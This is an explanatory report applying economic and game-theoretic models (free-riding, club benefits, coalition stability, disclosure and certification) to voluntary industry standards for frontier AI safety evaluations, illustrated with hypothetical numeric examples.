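# Participation and free-riding in voluntary industry standards for AI safety evaluation

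## Voluntary evaluation standards and two ways to free-ride on them

A voluntary standard sets requirements that a firm may adopt or decline without breaking the law. Wi-Fi is an example, since no law requires manufacturers to build it into laptops. Under a voluntary standard for AI safety, frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, would agree to run the same safety evaluations and let outsiders check the results. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves against its developer's intentions, or has safeguards that work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Any such scheme faces an old economic problem, because testing costs money and much of the benefit goes to companies that did not pay for it.

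### One standard from start to finish

Suppose five frontier developers want to know, before they release a model, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. (This case and its figures are hypothetical.) Their scientists write a test that specifies a set of planning tasks, the grading rules and the number of attempts the model gets. It also specifies the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out the most a model can do. The document has to include this because a tester who makes little effort will get a low score, and a low score on this test benefits the company. The developers publish the procedure but keep the individual tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The result is an open protocol, a published test procedure that anyone can read and that anyone with access to the model can run.

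The developers turn a protocol into a standard by attaching requirements to its use. They must run the test before every release, publish the score within thirty days, add safeguards if the score passes a stated threshold, and admit an outside examiner. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that this concreteness separates standards from principles such as "accountability" or "robustness"; principles alone give an examiner little to check. The paper also warns that lawyers use "standard" for an open-ended requirement (drive reasonably) and "rule" for a precise one (stay under 60 miles an hour), so a technical standard is closer to what they call a rule.

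When a developer runs the test and reports a low score, the public has only the company's word for it. In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information examines whether a firm's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor gets to see. At the lowest, the auditor typically has a few weeks with one system, can query several versions of it, can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and sees a limited amount of internal information. The next level takes months and adds extensive internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. In the biological case, the lowest level would probably be enough to rerun the test. To find out whether the company had run it eleven times and reported the most flattering result, an auditor would want the internal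 documents and staff interviews available at the next level.

If the audit goes well, an authorised body may issue a certificate, a public statement that the firm or product has met the standard. A hospital or ministry can then act on the certificate without reading the audit, so the certificate is no more reliable than the audit.

By contrast, a bare pledge such as "we will test our models for biological risks before release" lets the company choose the test, the effort and whether to tell anyone. Much of what governments and companies have announced falls between a pledge and a standard. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. But it sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test and names no auditors,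 and it comes with no penalties, supervising agency or government certificate, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. A signatory could satisfy it with the five developers' test or with a much weaker one.

### Who gains from a test they did not pay for

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can shut out those who did not pay. Safety testing produces several public goods. When a developer catches a dangerous model before release, everyone is safer, including its rivals and their customers. Any competitor can copy a published testing protocol for free. And if a voluntary standard persuades legislators to delay regulation, companies that haven't joined avoid that regulation too.

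Firms in an industry also share a reputation, which Lenox (2003) illustrates in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* with the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The accident killed thousands, and the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Outsiders could not easily tell careful plants from careless ones, so spending on safety did not protect the firms that had done it. AI developers are probably in a similar position, since few customers can judge how well a company tested a model.

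Free-riding means enjoying the benefits of others' compliance without bearing the cost. In the example, suppose the full test costs a developer $10 million, and each developer that runs it saves each of the five, including itself, $4 million in expected losses from accidents and scandal. If all five test, each gains $20 million, or $10 million after paying for its own test. But a developer that skips the test while the other four run it gains $16 million and spends nothing. Every developer has the same incentive to skip the test, and if all of them act on it, no testing happens.

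This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford describes AI companies as being in one in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He adds that a company that skips safety work also moves faster, which the calculation leaves out. In a race for market share, the delay from doing safety work may hurt a company more than the expense.

### Staying out and shirking

A company can free-ride on a standard by refusing to sign it, or by shirking, which means joining and then not doing what the standard requires. Sullivan's *The role of self-regulation* describes both in environmental schemes, where part of an industry may decline to take part while some signatories only pretend to comply. Outsiders can usually see which companies have stayed out, but they can't tell from the list of members which ones are shirking.

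Not every firm that stays out of a programme is a free-rider, though. Lenox's classification includes "loners", which do the work without joining. A developer would be a loner if it ran the biological test and published the result but stayed out because it disliked the organisation behind the standard. Counting only members as participants would wrongly class it as a free-rider.

The standard remedy for staying out is a club benefit, a gain that only members of a scheme receive. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) uses this idea to explain voluntary environmental programmes, whose members produce a public good, such as cleaner air, and in return get exclusive use of a respected brand. Suppose buyers' preference for certified models is worth $7 million to each certified developer. Complying still costs $10 million but now returns $11 million ($4 million in avoided losses and $7 million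 from buyers), so the holdout joins.

The same $7 million also rewards shirking. A developer that collects the certificate but skips the test saves the $10 million cost and forgoes $4 million in avoided losses, so it ends up $6 million ahead of an honest member. A reliable audit that strips shirkers of the certificate removes this advantage. But if the audit adds $2 million to each member's costs, honest membership costs $12 million and returns $11 million, and the developer is again better off not joining.

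So a measure against one kind of free-riding can worsen the other. *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash's study of programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes this as a tension between attracting members and upholding standards. Potoski and Prakash note that tiers can ease this tension, as in the LEED programme for green buildings, where participants choose among Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum. They also note that a larger membership makes a brand better known, but if everybody belongs, the brand no longer distinguishes the leaders. An AI standard could reach that point quickly, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

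Governments as well as customers can supply club benefits, sometimes without promising to. The EPA offered no favours to companies that joined its 33/50 programme, yet Innes and Sam, as reported by Potoski and Prakash, found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for non-participants. Some trade associations make participation a condition of membership. A minimum-participation rule addresses a different worry, that a firm will pay for the test while its rivals do not. Under such a rule, a standard binds its members only once a stated number of firms has joined.

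Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions as ways to curb shirking. They also insist on finding out why a firm shirks. It may be cheating, or it may lack the staff or knowledge to comply. They think the latter is most likely among small firms that joined because a customer insisted. A small AI developer with no biologists needs help running a test that requires biological expertise, and a fine would not provide that help. The severity of penalties is also limited because a member that dislikes its punishment can leave. Lenox adds that antitrust law restricts what competitors may do to one another, which rules out collective boycotts and makes fines legally risky.

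Weak checks also affect who joins. Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts firms that need its good reputation but have done less to earn it. A few larger, cleaner companies joined Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, but Lenox reports that dirtier firms were generally more likely to join. For its first decade, the programme let members monitor themselves and expelled nobody. The AI equivalent would be a developer that joins because it expects a bad score or a scandal and wants to be known as a member beforehand.

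The harm a single free-rider does depends on the hazard. Sullivan contrasts acute local pollution, where one firm's non-compliance may matter a lot, with global warming, where total emissions matter more. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon looks more like the first case, even though the damage would not be local. Four well-tested models offer little protection if a fifth, untested model gives the help that the others refuse.

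### The case for voluntary standards, and the case against

Mueller and Yoo make the most developed argument for voluntary standards. They compare standards with existing regulation and measure neither against an ideal. They argue first that the people who know how frontier models fail mostly work for AI companies, and that governments struggle to hire them when private salaries for new AI PhDs reach $800,000. Standards bodies can also act faster, because they need fewer formal steps to revise their documents. European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would serve a particular use, then had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT appeared. Standards also cross borders more easily than laws do, although Mueller and Yoo concede that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet did.

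Wildeford argues that voluntary standards can come before binding ones. Airlines followed voluntary safety practices before regulators turned them into rules, and a practice that works voluntarily gives legislators evidence that a law requiring it would be workable. A voluntary practice may have legal force even before such a law exists. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so if most developers run a test, a court can use that to judge a developer that did not.

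The obvious objection is that voluntary commitments can't be enforced, so a company can drop one whenever it likes. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and had removed the promise by early 2025. The French group CeSIA made a similar complaint about the Paris call for AI safety, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed in November 2026. CeSIA thought the call lacked effective enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

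Another objection is that companies write the rules they are supposed to follow. Mueller and Yoo accept much of this. Large companies can afford full-time standards staff, while civil society groups usually can't, and an incumbent may steer a standard to raise its smaller rivals' costs. Potoski and Prakash discuss the more cynical possibility that an industry sets up a programme mainly to head off legislation. They think this is plausible in some cases but doesn't discredit every programme, since one founded for bad reasons can still improve.

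Setting standards too quickly is also risky. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization planned a complete architecture for computer networks in advance. Many governments backed it, but it lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers already had working. Mueller and Yoo conclude from this that a premature standard can give an illusion of safety. That seems a real risk for AI tests, because a better method of eliciting a model's capabilities can make last year's reassuring score meaningless.

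Defenders answer the enforcement objection largely by pointing to the state. If companies fear a harsher law, they have a reason to make the voluntary scheme work. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* also suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission might punish signatories of the White House accord that fail to honour it. Other industries offer some support for this answer, since the more effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third-party checks, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. But the case for voluntary standards then depends on a government willing to legislate, which is awkward for anyone who favours them as a way to avoid legislation.

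The disagreement is sharpest over catastrophic risks. Sullivan thinks voluntary approaches suit fields where disaster is unlikely and technical uncertainty is high, and urges care where outcomes could be catastrophic. Frontier AI involves high technical uncertainty and could also cause a catastrophe. Wildeford cites the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Industries have often learned from such disasters, but a voluntary standard that improves after each failure is tolerable only if the failures are survivable.

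### The kinds of evidence

No AI evaluation standard has a long enough record to measure its results, so the evidence has to come from several sources. Researchers can use an economic model to work out which firms would join and which would comply, given assumptions about what firms want. A model can show that a scheme defeats itself, as in the $2 million audit example above, but its figures have to come from elsewhere. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different rules, such as with or without an audit, so they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the rule. However, the participants play for small sums and don't face pressure from a board or from a rival about to release a model.

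In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 American facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001, an international environmental management programme, improved facilities' compliance with government regulations. Lenox and King found no sign that members of Responsible Care cut toxic emissions faster than other firms. Programmes evidently differ, and so do the firms that choose them, so it is hard to separate the effect of joining from the effect of what kind of firm joins.

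Case studies follow a single industry in enough detail to show how a scheme gained or lost its authority. But there are few of them, and each industry had its own regulators, customers and disasters. The record of AI developers covers the relevant companies and tests, but only for a few firms over a few years. Some of the most ambitious commitments date from the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to tell whether developers will keep them over time.

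## Game theory: how many developers join a voluntary standard

The standard model of who joins a voluntary scheme comes from the study of price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) asks whether a cartel can hold together when any firm may leave. In its model, members cut output to raise the price, while firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at that price and so earn more than the members. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler's remark that the promoter of a merger gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

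That seems to doom every cartel, but a firm that leaves also changes the price. With one member fewer, the cartel holds back less output and the price falls. So a member has to compare its profit with what it would earn outside a smaller cartel. Write M(k) for a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) for an outsider's. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member gains by leaving: O(k − 1) ≤ M(k).
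- No outsider gains by joining: M(k + 1) ≤ O(k).

With a finite number of identical firms, there is always a cartel size at which no outsider gains by joining and no member gains by leaving. Suppose the cartel starts with one member and firms join one at a time for as long as joining pays. This process has to stop, and when it does, no member wants to leave because the last firm to join gained by doing so. In the paper's worked example, the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms.

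Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, applies the same reasoning to treaties that protect a public good, such as the ozone layer. No court can force a country to sign, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. In his model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then decide jointly whether to comply, based on what is best for them as a group, and finally each outsider decides alone. Barrett assumes that members do what they agreed, so countries can free-ride only by staying out.

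### Why six developers stop at three

Suppose six identical developers can join a standard that requires every member to run the earlier hypothetical test, which costs a developer $10 million and saves every developer, itself included, $4 million. No developer would run the test alone. If m developers join and all run it, each saves m times $4 million, so they comply only if that exceeds the $10 million cost. Two members would save only $8 million each, so compliance takes at least three, who would save $12 million each.

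| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (no tests) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 20 |

Three is the stable number. If one of three members leaves, the other two stop testing and the leaver gets 0 instead of 2. If a fourth developer joins, it goes from 12 to 6. In any larger group a member can leave without stopping the tests, and it comes out 6 ahead, because it saves the 10 and loses only the 4 that its own test was worth to it. (Strictly, a scheme with no members is stable too, since a lone joiner gains nothing. Barrett gets round this by assuming that a country joins whenever joining leaves it no worse off.)

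With three members, the six developers gain a total of 42, half of the 84 they would gain if everyone tested. Each outsider would also be better off with full membership, gaining 14 instead of 12, but no outsider can bring that about by joining on its own.

In Barrett's general result for this kind of problem, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit (here 10/4, so three). Lowering the cost of testing therefore does not always help. If the cost falls to 6, two members are enough to make testing worthwhile, so the third drops out and the total gain falls from 42 to 36. Everyone takes part only when the cost falls below 4, because each developer's own benefit from testing then exceeds the cost.

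A more expensive test has the opposite effect. At a cost of 22, testing is worthwhile only if all six developers join, so all six do, but each nets only 2. Barrett concludes from this pattern that countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement only when they have little to gain from it.

### An all-or-nothing rule

A minimum-participation rule set at six appears to solve the free-riding problem. If any developer refuses to join, nobody tests, and the refuser loses the payoff of 14 it would otherwise have had.

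But if one developer refuses anyway, the other five can either scrap the standard and get nothing, or ignore the rule, run their tests and net 10 each. They will run the tests, and the holdout will get 20. Since the holdout can work this out in advance, the rule doesn't deter it. A threat is credible only if those who have to carry it out would still want to when the time came. The highest credible minimum in the example is three, because if one of the three left, the other two would stop testing.

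The five might try to bind themselves by contract. Barrett points out that firms, unlike countries, can often sign contracts that a court will enforce. But the parties can also agree to rewrite a contract, and here all five would. A contract in which AI companies promise not to run safety tests would also be awkward to defend in public.

A lower minimum is still useful. Barrett notes that most treaties attract more parties than their minimum clause requires, which suggests to him that the clause mainly helps countries coordinate. With a minimum of three, the first developer to sign would know that it won't pay for a test alone.

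### Club benefits, strict and lenient

Rewarding members works better in the example. A developer gains a net 6 by leaving, so a club benefit above 6 is enough for every developer to join. With a benefit of 7, a developer would run the test even if no other developer did.

Walker (2001), in *An Institutional Analysis of Environmental Self-Regulation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who called such private rewards selective incentives. Walker expects self-regulation to succeed in small groups or where selective incentives exist. He also notes that consumers can free-ride. A hospital that buys a certified model pays all of the extra cost, while much of the added safety goes to people who paid nothing, so it may prefer to let other hospitals reward the careful developers.

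The benefit to each member may also shrink as membership grows. Suppose a developer saves 6 by staying out, and buyers who insist on a certificate are worth 28 in total, shared equally among the members. Four members get 7 each, so they stay. A fifth member would reduce each share to 5.6, which is less than the 6 saved by staying out, so membership stops at four.

Founders can also choose how much to demand of members, which is the difference between strict and lenient clubs in Potoski and Prakash's theory. A shorter test might cost 3 and save every developer 2. A developer would then gain only 1 by leaving this lenient club, so a club benefit of 2 brings in all six, and together they gain 54, not counting the club benefit. With the same club benefit, the full test would still have only three members and a total gain of 42.

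The lenient club does better here only because the short test is half as good as the full one and costs less than a third as much. That is a generous assumption for AI. If a dangerous ability shows up only under thorough elicitation, a short test may be worth close to nothing, and the six developers would still receive certificates for it.

### The threat of a law

Governments can also threaten to legislate if a voluntary scheme fails. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must meet a pollution target or face an emissions tax. In their simplest case, two identical firms each emit 10 units and earn $100, and the regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. A tax of $4 a unit would make each firm cut to 8 and leave it with $64 after tax. If both volunteer, they make the same cuts but pay no tax, so each earns $96. If only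 one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other makes no cuts and earns $100.

So one firm makes the entire reduction. It would prefer that the other firm did, but it still earns $84, compared with $64 under the tax. The regulator gets the full reduction, though at a higher cost than under the tax, because one deep cut costs more than two shallow ones. For larger industries, Dawson and Segerson find that the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members earn more by volunteering than they would under the tax, and all the other firms free-ride.

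A stricter target can undo this. If the regulator wants emissions down to 12 units, a lone volunteer earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, so having no volunteers becomes just as stable.

Dawson and Segerson contrast their result with an earlier model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which firms free-ride only by shirking, so every firm takes part but does too little. Both patterns seem possible for AI companies that want to prevent a law, since each company would like its rivals to provide most of the reassurance.

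A factory can make up for its neighbour's emissions by cutting more of its own, but a developer can't run safety tests on a rival's unreleased model. Legislators would therefore care which developers had tested as well as how many.

If legislators threaten to make testing mandatory, the number of developers that join the standard depends on how many volunteers the legislators require. In the example with six developers, a law might make all of them test and burden each with a further 9 in paperwork and delay, leaving each with a net payoff of 5. If legislators will hold off only when all six volunteer, all six join, because refusing would reduce a developer's net payoff from 14 to 5. If legislators require only four volunteers, four join. Each of the four nets 6, slightly more than under the law, and a fifth has no reason to join because it gets 16 by staying out.

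By the same arithmetic, the standard's members might welcome legislation. Without any threat of legislation, each of the three members nets 2 and would be better off under the law, while each outsider gets 12 and would be worse off. A company that pays for a standard many of its rivals haven't joined therefore has a commercial reason to ask for a law that covers them.

*The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) describes two ways outsiders benefit from an agreement in a market with few firms. The signatories may forestall regulation of the whole industry, and they may spread cheaper methods of cutting pollution. Developers that joined an AI standard would benefit outsiders in similar ways if they satisfied legislators and published their test protocols.

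### Commitments in a race

In the analysis so far, no developer gains on its rivals by skipping a test. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a race in which two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer gives up some payoff each round and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one gives up nothing and advances faster, at 1.5 in the main results. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The model has a population of 100 developers, which meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

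At that speed, the probability of disaster defines three zones. Below about 33%, developers do better, individually and together, by taking risks. Between about 33% and 78%, they would do better if everyone were safe, but copying one another leads them to be unsafe. Above 78%, they choose safety without any help. These calculations count only the developers' own payoffs, not harm to the public.

Punishing all unsafe conduct can solve the dilemma in the middle zone, but it suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where taking risks benefits the developers. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one developer then breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution can slow it down, though a rival that does so also loses some speed. A developer that openly refuses to commit faces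 no penalty.

This produces the best result for the developers in all three zones. When the danger is low, open risk-takers dominate. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful developers commit, comply and punish cheats. At higher levels of danger, developers play safe without committing. However, the result depends on punishers losing little speed themselves. When they lose as much speed as the cheats they punish, some developers sign and then break their word.

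The commitment works because the successful strategy is to be safe only if the rival has also committed, and to race otherwise, so a developer cannot free-ride by refusing to commit. This is in effect an all-or-nothing rule for two players, which Barrett's analysis shows is always credible. With six developers, five may prefer to go ahead without the sixth. Han and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to larger groups but leave group commitments to future work. The six-developer example gives some reason to doubt that the result for commitments will carry over.

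Replacing one group standard with agreements between pairs of developers would avoid that problem, but six developers would need 15 agreements. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that having few AI companies makes it easier for them to find partners and notice violations, but that they still have to pay to set up and verify each deal.

In the model by Han and colleagues, the risk-taker loses its winnings in a disaster and its rival is unharmed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The two firms in this model sign no agreement. Each continuously chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the most capable model gets further ahead of what safety research can handle.

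Both firms race if the danger is low enough, but if it is high enough, racing can't last, because the leader prefers to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A voluntary standard might matter most here, since a public agreement could shift those expectations. Restraint is also harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that keeps racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports testing models still in development, though developers may be reluctant to reveal so much.

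### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each one's decision affects the others, as the models require. D'Aspremont and colleagues show that no cartel is stable if every firm is too small for its exit to move the price. A partial standard is also more useful in a small industry, since three members are half of an industry of six but a negligible part of one of thousands.

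The assumption that members decide together is less secure. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny in the United States may deter companies even from beneficial joint testing. If competitors can't discuss what they will all do without legal risk, the standard may never reach three members.

Barrett also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. He argues that a treaty that deters countries from leaving also deters shirking, because a shirker can do no more harm than a country that leaves. This fails if shirking is secret. If one of the three members secretly skips its test, it nets 8 instead of 2, while the other two each pay 10 for a benefit of 8 and don't know that they are losing money.

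The members could pay for audits. *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) examines how such costs affect participation. In the example, the effect depends on why members stay. If audits add 3 to each member's costs, three members can no longer break even, so membership rises to four. But if a club benefit of 7 had brought in all six developers, the same audit would cut membership to two, because leaving would now save each developer 9, more than the club benefit it would lose.

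AI developers are also not identical. A very large company might lose so much business in a scandal that its own test would save it more than the 10 it cost, so it would test whatever the others did. For a small company, 10 may be a large part of its budget. Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations.

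Larger developers could pay smaller ones to take part. A fourth test is worth 12 to the three existing members together, and joining costs the fourth developer 6, so the three could cover that cost and still gain. But each of the three would then do even better by leaving and letting the others pay, so they would need a binding contract. Companies, unlike countries, can make one if antitrust law allows it.

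The limit stays at three even though developers deal with one another repeatedly, release after release. If they are patient enough, a threat to stop testing for good after any lapse can keep any number of them testing, but Barrett objects that they would renegotiate. Under the punishment he settles on, a developer that skipped a test makes amends by testing alone for one round while the others sit out. With six developers, each of the five punishers gets 4 in that round but would get 14 by forgiving the offender at once, so they forgive it and the punishment deters nobody. With three developers, each punisher gets 4 by sitting out and only 2 by forgiving, so the threat is credible.

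Developers may have better punishments than refusing to test. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer deters free-riders with trade restrictions, which hurt outsiders more than members. Cloud companies could do something roughly similar by refusing to host uncertified models, if that were legal. But the threat of later punishment does little to deter a developer that expects to win the race outright. In Han and colleagues' main results, the prize for winning is 10,000, while the market is worth only 4 a round over about 100 rounds.

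The most important assumption may be that each extra test adds the same amount of safety. With biological weapons, a single untested model may cancel the benefit of testing all the others. Suppose six tests still save every developer 24 but five save nothing. A developer's net gain now falls from 14 to 0 if it leaves the full group, so full membership is stable. The all-or-nothing rule also becomes credible, since the remaining five would gain nothing by testing without it. The difficulty is that each developer will test only if it trusts all the others to do so, and one careless or incapable company removes the benefit for everyone.

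This makes new entrants a serious problem, but the models all fix the number of firms in advance. In the original example, a seventh developer changes little, since three still test and four free-ride. But where safety depends on every developer, an untested newcomer can cancel the protection that the other six provide by testing. A club benefit is the remedy most likely to keep working after a newcomer arrives, because the newcomer can earn the certificate on the same terms as everyone else. The benefit won't help if the newcomer gives its model away or sells to customers who don't care about certificates.

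## Economic models of costly tests that inform rivals

So far, this report has counted only the money developers spend on a safety test. But a test also produces some information that is useful to competitors. A score on a biology test shows roughly what a model can do, and a full account of how testers elicited those capabilities may show a rival how to get more out of its own model. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when firms voluntarily reveal such information, starting from an argument that they will reveal all of it.

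### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose six developers have tested their models for safety, and the models scored 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, with higher scores for safer models. (The figures here and in later examples are hypothetical.) Each developer can prove its model's score at no cost. Buyers know the six scores but not which developer has which, and each point that buyers credit to a model is worth $1 million to its developer.

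If every developer stays silent, buyers assume each has the average score, 35, so the developer with 60 does better by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent developers score at most 50 and average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The same reasoning applies to the developers with 40, 30 and 20 in turn. Only the developer with 10 has no reason to publish, because buyers can already infer its score from its silence.

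Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached this result independently in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls it the "unraveling" argument. If it held for AI, a standard would only have to make scores provable, and competition would then lead developers to disclose them.

In practice developers disclose much less. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results on release. Companies also disclosed less about risks than about capabilities. Good capability results help sell the product, while reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

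The argument is weak in assuming that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A low score on a test of dangerous biological skills reassures a regulator, but a drug company may conclude that the model is bad at biology. A developer that doesn't know which reader matters more may prefer not to disclose the score.

### When publishing has a price

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) modeled disclosure as costly. The cost may be a legal or administrative expense, or the business a firm loses because competitors learn from what it discloses.

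Suppose publishing a score costs each of the six developers $12 million. The developer with 60 still publishes, since it keeps 48 instead of 35. The developer with 50 also publishes, keeping 38 instead of 30, as does the one with 40, keeping 28 instead of 25. The developer with 30 stays silent because it would keep only 18 by publishing, while buyers credit the remaining silent group with an average of 20. The process stops there, with half the developers silent, and buyers can no longer tell a mediocre model from the worst one. If publishing cost $25 million or more, even the best developer would gain nothing by going first.

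In Verrecchia's model, as Zhu sets out in lecture slides, a manager withholds any result at or below a threshold. Leaving aside a discount for risk, the threshold x satisfies

x − c = the average of all results at or below x,

where c is the cost of disclosure. If scores are spread evenly upwards from zero, that average is x/2, so the threshold is twice the cost.

The calculation uses the same cost for every firm, which is doubtful for AI. The company with the best results may also have the methods most worth copying. If so, it has the most to lose by publishing, and buyers would learn even less from its decision not to publish.

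### When outsiders don't know who ran the test

Firms may withhold information even when disclosing it is free. Ronald Dye (1985), and later Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988), considered firms that may have no information to disclose.

In a simple example with 18 developers, six never ran the test and twelve did, with two developers getting each score of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. If the four developers that scored 10 or 20 don't publish, buyers can't distinguish them from the six untested ones, whose models would average 35 if tested. The average for all ten silent developers is 27, so a developer with a score of 20 gains by hiding it and one with a score of 30 gains by publishing. The untested developers lose out because buyers suspect they may be hiding low scores and rate their models at 27 instead of 35.

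A standard can make a developer's silence informative without requiring anyone to publish a score. If every member has to run the test and outsiders can confirm that it did, a member that publishes nothing must have a result it would rather not show. An audit that verifies only that a test took place would therefore be useful, although it wouldn't stop a developer from picking its best run to publish.

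### Exposure in the six-developer example

In the earlier example of a voluntary standard, each test cost the member running it 10 and saved every developer 4, and three of six developers joined. Suppose each member also has an exposure cost of 4, which is the business it loses when rivals learn from its results. Members then gain from testing only if their combined tests save each of them more than 14, which takes four members instead of three.

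| Exposure cost | Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 40 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | – | 12 |
| 15 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, membership doubles while the total gain falls by more than two-thirds. A more expensive test would have the same effect. So having more members doesn't prove that a standard is better. In this example, membership is largest just before the exposure cost gets high enough to make the standard fail. At an exposure cost of 15, each member would lose 1 even in a full group of six, so nobody joins.

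Exposure also raises the club benefit needed to keep every developer in the group from 6 to 10, because a developer that leaves a full group now saves 14 and loses 4.

The totals treat exposure as a pure loss. If whatever an exposed member lost went in equal shares to the other five developers, four developers would still join, but the six together would gain 56, because the loss would only move money between them. Whether publication destroys value or merely lets competitors catch up matters a good deal to the public, but an individual developer has the same reason to resist exposure in either case.

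### How much a certifier reveals

A developer that won't publish its results may still let a certifier see them and announce a pass. The certifier then decides how much to tell buyers. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains.

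The six developers with scores from 10 to 60 show why. Suppose the certifier sets the passing score at 10, so that everyone passes. Buyers assume that a certified developer has the average score, 35, and that a developer without a certificate has the lowest, 10. Each developer will therefore pay up to $25 million for a certificate that gives buyers no new information, and the certifier collects up to $150 million. If it published exact scores instead, its fee would work like the disclosure cost above. At a fee of $14 million, the top three would pay, for a total of $42 million, and no fee would bring in half of $150 million.

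*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) finds that a profit-maximising certifier leaves some sellers uninformed about their own quality. As in Dye's work, buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller has something to hide. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise test that gave the market more information.

A certifier may also issue a simple pass for reasons other than self-interest. When publishing an exact score costs $12 million, only the top three developers take part. If the certifier instead issues a pass for scores of 30 or more at the same cost, a fourth joins, because buyers would credit each of the four with a score of 45. Buyers can no longer tell 30 from 60, but they can now tell 30 from 20. *Coarse Grades* points out that American energy labels use both approaches: the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product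 met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures for energy use.

It also matters who pays for an audit, and Stahl and Strausz (2017) give a reason to prefer that the audited company does. When sellers pay for certification, buyers can infer from a missing certificate that the seller has something to conceal. Buyers can infer nothing from a missing certificate if they are the ones who pay, and the certifier then has an incentive to keep the market opaque so that they need its services. This is a good argument for letting developers pay, provided that the fee doesn't also buy a lenient examiner or a veto over the report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 AI providers had committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. If a developer can suppress a bad report, outsiders again have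 to guess whether an evaluation happened.

### Choosing a friendly standards body

Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition may have the opposite effect if certifiers compete to please the firms they certify. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study a sponsor, such as a technology's owner, that chooses between more and less independent certifiers to persuade users of the technology's worth. The sponsor can also make concessions to users, which for AI might be a promise to publish scores or to delay a release after a bad result.

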